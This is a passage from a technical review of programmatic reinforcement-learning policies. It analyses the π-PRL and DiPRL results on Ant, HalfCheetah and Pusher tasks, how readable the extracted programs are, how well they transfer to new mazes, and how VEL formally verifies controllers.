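4. The method learns a separate program for each step of the plan, with a reward for getting closer to the next cell. Training for each program starts from the states where the previous program ended.

In Ant Push, a movable block stands in front of the goal, so the rules also let the Ant push the block one cell if the cell behind it is free. In Ant Fall, the Ant has to push a block into a rift and walk across, so one more rule turns the block into a bridge.

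The table compares the method's success rates with those of two other methods over five seeds. In HIRO, one neural network sets sub-goals for another. A-AVI also plans over abstract states, but has to learn what its abstract actions do.

| Task | Planner with programs | HIRO | A-AVI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant ⊃-Maze | 84% ± 6 | 82% ± 4 | 77% ± 8 |
| Ant Push | 94% ± 8 | 46% ± 8 | 42% ± 12 |
| Ant Fall | 65% ± 5 | 37% ± 15 | 52% ± 5 |

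The planner's advantage is large on Ant Push, moderate on Ant Fall and negligible in the maze. Some of that advantage must come from the hand-written rules, since HIRO has no map and A-AVI starts without the information that a block can become a bridge. Qiu and Zhu did not try the same plan with neural networks in place of the programs, so the results do not isolate what the programs contribute.

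### Reruns by other groups

In 2024, Wu, Shen and colleagues used the 2022 method as a baseline in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policy for Generalization within Task Domain*. They tested it on seven planning and robot-arm tasks, with PPO as the training algorithm and 10 seeds. On the tasks used for training, the program needed fewer steps to finish than a PPO neural network on three and more on four. For example, the program took 118 steps to collect three stars on a map, while the network took 211, but it took 423 steps to solve the Tower of Hanoi with three discs, while the network took 187.

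Hu and colleagues reran the four robot tasks in 2026 with three seeds. They recorded the reward of the trained tree, of the program immediately after extraction, and of the same program after its final training. The last column shows DiPRL, their own variant.

| Task | Trained tree | After extraction | After final training | DiPRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant Cross Maze | 363 ± 180 | −506 ± 105 | −224 ± 226 | 220 ± 76 |
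| Ant Random Goal | 337 ± 46 | 237 ± 24 | 265 ± 62 | 413 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 ± 479 | −849 ± 627 | −444 ± 916 | 724 ± 52 |
| Pusher | −82.4 ± 2.8 | −102.7 ± 0.7 | −80.4 ± 1.5 | −78.6 ± 1.6 |

Extraction lowered the score on Ant Cross Maze by 870 points, and the final training regained only about a third of them. The Ant ended 2.8 units from its goal when the tree controlled it, 6.3 units after extraction and 4.4 after the final training. Pusher was the only continuous-action task to recover fully. On DoorKey, which has discrete actions, extraction cut the reward from 0.63 to 0.32, but the final training brought it back to 0.66.

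These results don't necessarily refute the 2022 paper, in which the extracted programs recovered the tree's performance on all four robot tasks. Hu and colleagues replace each soft branch with a hard threshold when they extract a program, whereas Qiu and Zhu keep the soft branches, so the two sets of results are for different programs.

On HalfCheetah Hurdle, the tree had put almost all its weight on one architecture by the end of the search, and extraction discarded less than 1 per cent of the weight on average. The reward still fell by about 1,100, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the hard thresholds. The programs extracted for this task in 2022 had soft branches and needed essentially no further training. Hard thresholds may also make it harder to regain the lost reward through training, because they provide no derivative for adjusting the tests unless the code substitutes an approximation.

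The rerun also gave the search fewer steps on two tasks. On Ant Cross Maze, Hu and colleagues spent 2.5 million steps on the search, half of their total, compared with 5 million for the search alone in 2022. On Pusher, the search had 50,000 steps instead of 200,000. Shorter searches cannot explain the losses on HalfCheetah Hurdle and Ant Random Goal, where the search ran longer than in 2022.

The short search may have produced poor architectures on Ant Cross Maze. The extracted programs from the three runs had an average depth of 2.33 with a standard deviation of 1.89, so the depths must have been 1, 1 and 5. A program of depth 1 has no tests. If its one controller blends the primitives in fixed shares, as in the 2022 language, it cannot steer towards three different goals. Hu and colleagues started from the original code but do not state whether their programs call the primitives.

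The rerun therefore gives no reason to doubt the 2022 scores for programs with soft branches. But readers should not expect the same scores from those programs with ordinary if-then-else branches, which is how most people would read the printed code. A simple experiment that is still missing would be to extract a program after a full-length search and score it with both kinds of branch.

### DiPRL's remedy

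DiPRL pushes the tree towards a single program while it is still training, so that extraction has little left to discard. It measures how undecided the tree is by its entropy:

H = −Σ p_d log p_d

Here p_d is the share of the program with depth d. The invented tree from the previous section, with shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, has an entropy of 1.09. Shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would lower it to 0.11.

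Training maximises the usual reward objective minus a penalty, α(H − H_target). H_target is a tenth of the maximum entropy, or about 0.18 for six programs. The weight α starts close to zero, rises while the entropy H is above the target and falls once it is below. Training can therefore explore several architectures before it has to settle on one.

Hu and colleagues prove that low entropy limits the damage from extraction:

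|change in performance| ≤ Δ/(1 − γ) · m ≤ Δ/(1 − γ) · H

m is the share of the deleted programs, γ is the discount factor, and Δ is the largest difference in average future reward between the kept and deleted programs. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the guarantee is strong only when H is very small. DiPRL's entropy ended at or near zero on all nine tasks. The proof covers the deletion of programs but not the switch to hard thresholds, so only experiments support the claim that DiPRL's programs still work after that switch.

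That evidence is good, though it rests on three seeds. With hard thresholds and no final training, DiPRL's programs scored higher than the rerun's π-PRL programs on all four robot tasks. Hu and colleagues report that DiPRL scored 413 on Ant Random Goal, higher than even the π-PRL tree, which scored 337. On Ant Cross Maze, DiPRL scored lower than the tree (220 against 363), but its Ant ended closer to the goal (1.8 units away against 2.8).

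DiPRL's improvement over π-PRL comes only partly from avoiding losses at extraction. On MountainCar with discrete actions, DiPRL scored −111, while the π-PRL tree scored −173 even before extraction. DiPRL also uses its whole training budget in a single phase, so on Ant Cross Maze it had twice as many steps for the search as π-PRL.

The penalty must be neither too weak nor too strict. On DoorKey, the standard settings gave a reward of 0.95. With α fixed at 0.01, the reward fell from 0.62 to 0.13 at extraction. With a target entropy of zero, training seems to have settled on an architecture too early, and the final program scored 0.61.

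## What has been shown about reading, transferring and verifying the programs

Qiu and Zhu describe their programs as highly interpretable, and their main example is a program for Ant Cross Maze. In the maze's coordinates, x increases upward and y increases to the left. The Ant starts at (0, 0), and the goals are at (6, 6) on the left, (12, 0) straight ahead and (6, −6) on the right. The program has two tests and three controllers:

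if test 1 passes, then 95% up + 5% left

else if test 2 passes, then 95% left + 5% right

else 87% right + 13% down

The percentages are the shares of the pretrained primitives. Both tests use the Ant's position, the goal's position (Gx, Gy), the angle arctan(y/x) and the distance from the start. Test 1 is:

−2.052x + 0.049y + 0.440Gx + 0.181Gy + 0.241 · arctan(y/x) + 1.443 · √(x² + y²) − 0.202 > 0

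The controllers are easy to read, but few people could tell from the formula where test 1 passes in the maze. Qiu and Zhu therefore draw activation maps, which colour each position by the share that the soft branches give to one controller. For the goal on the right, the "up" controller dominates near the start and the "right" controller takes over farther on, so the Ant follows a curve up and to the right. The "left" controller stays inactive. Working through the printed coefficients gives the same pattern, as the table shows for three points on the line straight up from the start.

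| x | Share of "up" controller | Share of "right" controller | Total "up" | Total "right" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 68% | 32% | 64% | 28% |
| 3 | 38% | 62% | 36% | 54% |
| 6 | 9% | 91% | 9% | 79% |

For the goal straight ahead, the printed coefficients do not match the map. Qiu and Zhu report that the "up" controller has a share close to 1 everywhere below that goal. At (10, 0), the coefficients give it a share of only 0.27, and most of the rest goes to the "right" controller, although there is a wall on that side. The program may rescale its inputs first, but the paper's list of inputs does not mention rescaling. The appendix also describes the "left" controller as moving the Ant right.

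One test in the program for Ant Random Goal is much easier to read. Its coefficients for x and Gx are 0.899 and −0.893, and those for y and Gy are 0.397 and −0.394. Leaving out two small terms, the test is therefore roughly:

0.9 · (x − Gx) + 0.4 · (y − Gy) > 2.05

The test passes when the goal is far enough below the Ant and to its right, and the program then uses a controller that mixes 51 per cent "down" with 49 per cent "right". The algorithm learned from reward to compare the Ant's position with the goal's. This comparison was not programmed in, and a reader can see it in the code.

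Reading can also show that part of a program does nothing useful. In the Pusher program, the first controller mixes 74 per cent "push down" with 26 per cent "push left", and its test is:

5.041 − 1.370 · (object's distance from the origin) + 0.621 · (arm's distance from the origin) > 0

The object starts at most 1.41 units from the origin, and the target is 1 unit away. As long as the object stays within 1.41 units, the left side is at least 3.1, so the first controller's share is at least 95.7 per cent. This calculation confirms Qiu and Zhu's activation map, in which only the first branch is ever active.

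Qiu and Zhu also interpret the same program as using less "push down" as the object nears the target, which they suggest may keep the object moving at a constant speed. By the printed numbers, the share of "push down" varies by only about one percentage point. With the arm's distance held fixed, this share rises as the object moves away from the origin, which is the opposite of their description.

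The HalfCheetah program is the easiest to read. It always mixes 95 per cent "forward" with 5 per cent "jump", so a reader sees at once that it has no rule for when to jump, even though it receives the position of the next hurdle and the distance to it. A reader cannot tell from the program how the robot clears three hurdles without such a rule, because that depends on the primitives and the robot's physics.

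The Ant's maze program contains 26 numbers, 14 in its tests and 12 in its controllers. Each of its four primitives is a neural network with two layers of 256 units, and the connections between those layers alone have about 65,000 weights. A reader can tell from the program which way the Ant is meant to go, but not how it keeps its balance or what it does when it bumps into a wall. Even "51 per cent down and 49 per cent right" describes an average of motor torques. The experiments showed that this average makes the robot walk diagonally, which no one could deduce from the code.

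### Tests of whether anyone understands such programs

Qiu and Zhu report no study with human readers. Hu and colleagues, whose DiPRL programs have almost the same form, call such a study important future work. They also warn that people may trust a policy too much because its syntax is readable, even if nobody has validated its behaviour.

A cheaper way to test interpretability is to use language models, as Bashir, Bowling and Lelis did in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023). They asked GPT-4 to explain a program in plain language, without programming jargon or a line-by-line account. A second copy of GPT-4 then tried to rebuild the program from only that explanation and a description of the programming language. The score measures how closely the best of five attempts matches the original program's behavior.

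In the first test, GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary C programs but none of the ten deliberately unreadable ones that solve the same problems. The second test used 20 machine-written policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game. The rebuilt policies chose the same action as the originals in 94 per cent of situations, compared with 73 per cent for another policy picked at random from the same set. Adding 10 useless lines to each policy lowered the agreement to 87 per cent, and adding 23 lowered it to 73 per cent.

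These results have little bearing on π-PRL. The MicroRTS policies consist of named commands such as "train", "harvest" and "attack", which are easy to put into words, while the difficult parts of the maze program are weighted sums. The test allows numbers in an explanation, so a model could pass just by listing the coefficients. Bashir and colleagues mention π-PRL and doubt that such programs stay interpretable when they are deep and have many inputs. They also say that user studies should remain the gold standard.

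Researchers have tested whether people can follow related policies. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people traced the decisions of a tree, a list of rules and a small neural network that balance a pole on a cart. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) asked people to compute the output of tree policies for continuous actions, which are closely related to Qiu and Zhu's affine programs. In *ReShap* (2026), Qian, Guo and Zhao gave 50 people a decision tree for the video game MsPacman and asked which action it would choose.

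All three tasks measure whether a person can follow a policy from one input to one output, which people can do without understanding the policy. The tree in Qian and colleagues' study tests conditions such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81", where a neural network computes feature 13 from the screen and nobody has worked out what it represents. The robot programs' inputs have clear meanings, but their outputs have the same problem because they come from neural networks.

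The form of the tests probably also affects how easy the programs are to read. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites user studies that favour ordinary decision trees, which compare one variable with a threshold, over "oblique" trees, which test weighted sums. π-PRL's tests are oblique. A useful experiment would be to show people the maze program, with and without the activation maps, and ask them where the Ant will turn.

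### Transfer to new mazes

Qiu and Zhu claim that their programs generalize well because they are highly interpretable. In one test, they removed the maze's walls and set goals at (14, −8) and (14, 8), beyond any goal used in training. The maze program reached both goals.

In a second test, Qiu and Zhu enlarged the maze and moved the goals to (8, 8), (14, 0) and (8, −8). They ran the program and the Composition-SAC network 50 times each without further training. The table gives the final distance to the goal as a fraction of the starting distance.

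| Policy | Goal radius 1 | Goal radius 1.5 | Goal radius 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Program | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| Composition-SAC | 0.28 ± 0.08 | 0.26 ± 0.06 | 0.23 ± 0.05 |

The program clearly did better, but it did not fully solve the new maze. The goals are 11.3 to 14 units from the start, so a score of 0.16 means the Ant stopped about two units from the centre of a goal with a radius of one. The test compares only one program with a neural baseline, so the 50 runs show how much results vary between runs, but not how well other programs from the same method would transfer.

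Reading the program helps explain why it transfers. Test 1 includes the goal's coordinates, so the point where the Ant switches from "up" to "right" moves with the goal. With the printed coefficients, this point shifts from about x = 2.2 for the goal at (6, −6) to x = 3.1 for the goal at (8, −8), roughly in proportion to the goal's distance. But a small neural network with the same six inputs might learn a similar rule, and Qiu and Zhu don't report testing one.

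Rajabpour and colleagues ran that kind of control for other benchmarks on which programs had seemed to generalize better than networks. They did not rerun the Ant mazes. On the TORCS racing tracks, they suspected that the programs coped with new tracks mainly because they drove more slowly. They halved the reward for forward speed and trained new networks:

- Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the easier training track. Of those 13, 76 per cent also completed one new track and 69 per cent completed another.
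- Of 15 networks, 4 learned to complete the harder training track, and all 4 completed both of its test tracks.

With the original reward, every network had crashed on all four new tracks. The cautious networks were more reliable but slower, taking 1:17 to lap the easier training track, longer than either the original networks or the program.

In Karel, a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Earlier networks saw the whole grid or used a complex memory, and most failed when the grid grew to 100 by 100 cells. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network only what the programs could observe, plus its own last action. It scored a perfect 1.00 on four of five tasks, on both small and large grids. On the large grid, the programs from an earlier study scored 1.00 on two of those four tasks and 0.21 and 0.45 on the other two. Both methods failed on the fifth task.

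On the parking task, both kinds of policy did badly in the tighter test cases. The success rate fell less for the state-machine programs than for the networks, but the programs had solved only 26 per cent of the training cases, compared with 86 per cent for the networks.

Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that much of the reported gap came from differences in inputs, rewards and network design. This weakens the inference from the reshaped maze, because the program may have scored better for reasons other than being readable, or even being a program.

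They still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that need data structures such as stacks and queues. For a large maze with few walls, a language model guided by an evolutionary search wrote a breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of places to explore. This program solved mazes of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells, while a neural network with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11. The result comes from a single run, and the breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells. π-PRL would not have this advantage, because its language has no queues, stacks or loops.

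### Verification came in 2023

The 2022 paper contains no formal proofs. *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) added them with a tool called VEL, which tries to prove that a program trained by the 2022 algorithm is correct. If the proof fails, VEL adjusts the program's parameters until the proof succeeds. VEL verifies the controller itself, whereas the 2019 shield guards a neural network with a separate verified program.

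Their running example is the Van der Pol oscillator, a system with two state variables:

x₁′ = x₂

x₂′ = (1 − x₁²) · x₂ − x₁ + u

The primes denote rates of change, and u is the controller's action. The system starts in a small square around (−0.5, 0.5). Within six seconds it has to reach a square around the origin, where both variables are between −0.05 and 0.05, without entering a rectangular obstacle on the way. The 2022 algorithm produced this program:

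if 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0 then 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35 else 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71

At the starting point the test's total is about −7.9, so the "else" controller runs first. Wang and Zhu explain that this controller steers the system away from the obstacle, and that the "then" controller takes over to bring it to the target.

### Following every possible run at once

The program reached the target in extensive simulations, but that is not a proof. Reachability analysis instead computes a region that contains every state the system could reach from any starting point. VEL uses an existing tool, Flow*, and proceeds as follows:

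1. Enclose all the starting states in a region.
2. Evaluate the program on the whole region, including its soft branches, to enclose every action it could take there.
3. Apply the equations of motion to all these states and actions for 0.05 seconds. The result encloses every state the system could pass through before the program's next decision.
4. Repeat from the end of that interval, for 120 intervals in total.

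If no region touches the obstacle and the last one lies inside the target, the program is correct for every starting state.

The regions have to be somewhat too large because the exact sets have complicated shapes. Simple boxes would grow quickly. If x is between 0 and 1, for example, box arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two terms as independent. Flow* uses Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. The polynomial records how quantities depend on each other, so the overestimate grows more slowly.

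Approximation errors still accumulate during verification. For the oscillator, the computed regions kept expanding and the last one extended outside the target, so the first attempt at a proof failed, though the program itself may have been correct.

### Training against the proof

When a proof fails, VEL computes a loss that it can then reduce. The loss for each region is how far its worst state violates the requirement. For example, if the target ends at x₁ = 0.05 and the last region extends to 0.08 but meets the target's other limits, the loss is 0.03. VEL computes a similar loss for every region that overlaps the obstacle. The program's loss L is the largest of all these losses, and the proof is complete if L is zero.

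Flow* provides no derivatives, so VEL lowers L with the same kind of random search as the 2019 method. For each update, it picks several random directions, reruns the analysis with the program's parameters shifted slightly each way along each direction, and averages the results. Whereas the 2019 method scored programs on simulated runs, VEL scores them on the enclosing regions, so it can also learn to avoid behaviour that is safe but hard to prove safe. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot do this, because the analysis's approximation errors never appear in a simulation.

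### Results and limits

VEL produced a proven program for all 14 benchmarks. Seven passed at the first attempt, and the other seven needed further training. The table shows some of VEL's times in seconds, alongside the times two tools, ReachNN* and Verisig, took to verify neural networks trained on the same tasks. B1 and B3 are small nonlinear test systems.

| Benchmark | Final proof | Total with further training | ReachNN* | Verisig |
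|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B1 | 27.3 | 86.6 | 69 | 49 |
| B3 | 1.96 | not needed | 130 | 47 |
| Oscillator | 1.7 | 25.7 | no proof | no proof |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5.6 | 196.0 | no proof | 1,512 |
| Cart-pole | 9.0 | not needed | no proof | no proof |
| MountainCar | 233 | not needed | not applicable | 52 |

MountainCar is the exception to the general speed advantage. Wang and Zhu model it as a hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion with sudden switches, and VEL is not yet optimized for such systems.

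Qiu and Zhu say they do not intend the table as a contest between tools, and there is good reason not to read it as one. The neural networks had one attempt at a proof each, and at least one of the two tools succeeded on 10 of the 14. The programs passed only 7 at their first attempt, so their perfect final score owes much to the further training. Each update in that training needs many runs of the analysis, which is practical because the programs are short enough that a run usually takes seconds.

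For three benchmarks, including the oscillator, the guarantee has no time limit. Wang and Zhu prove that any run starting in the target region stays safe and ends back in that region. The next run then starts there too, so the same proof covers it and every run after it.

VEL may fail on a new problem because the loss can stop falling before it reaches zero. When it succeeds, the proof covers only the stated starting region, which for the oscillator is a square 0.02 wide. The proof also depends on known equations of motion, so it does not cover a real machine that behaves differently. It applies to the program with soft branches, and replacing them with ordinary if-then-else branches would require a new proof.

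The benchmarks are also small. Their requirements involve two to four state variables, and all the programs use affine controllers. Wang and Zhu did not verify the maze programs. A proof for one would have to cover four neural primitives and the physics of a walking robot, and the neural verifiers in the table failed on some networks with only 20 units per layer.
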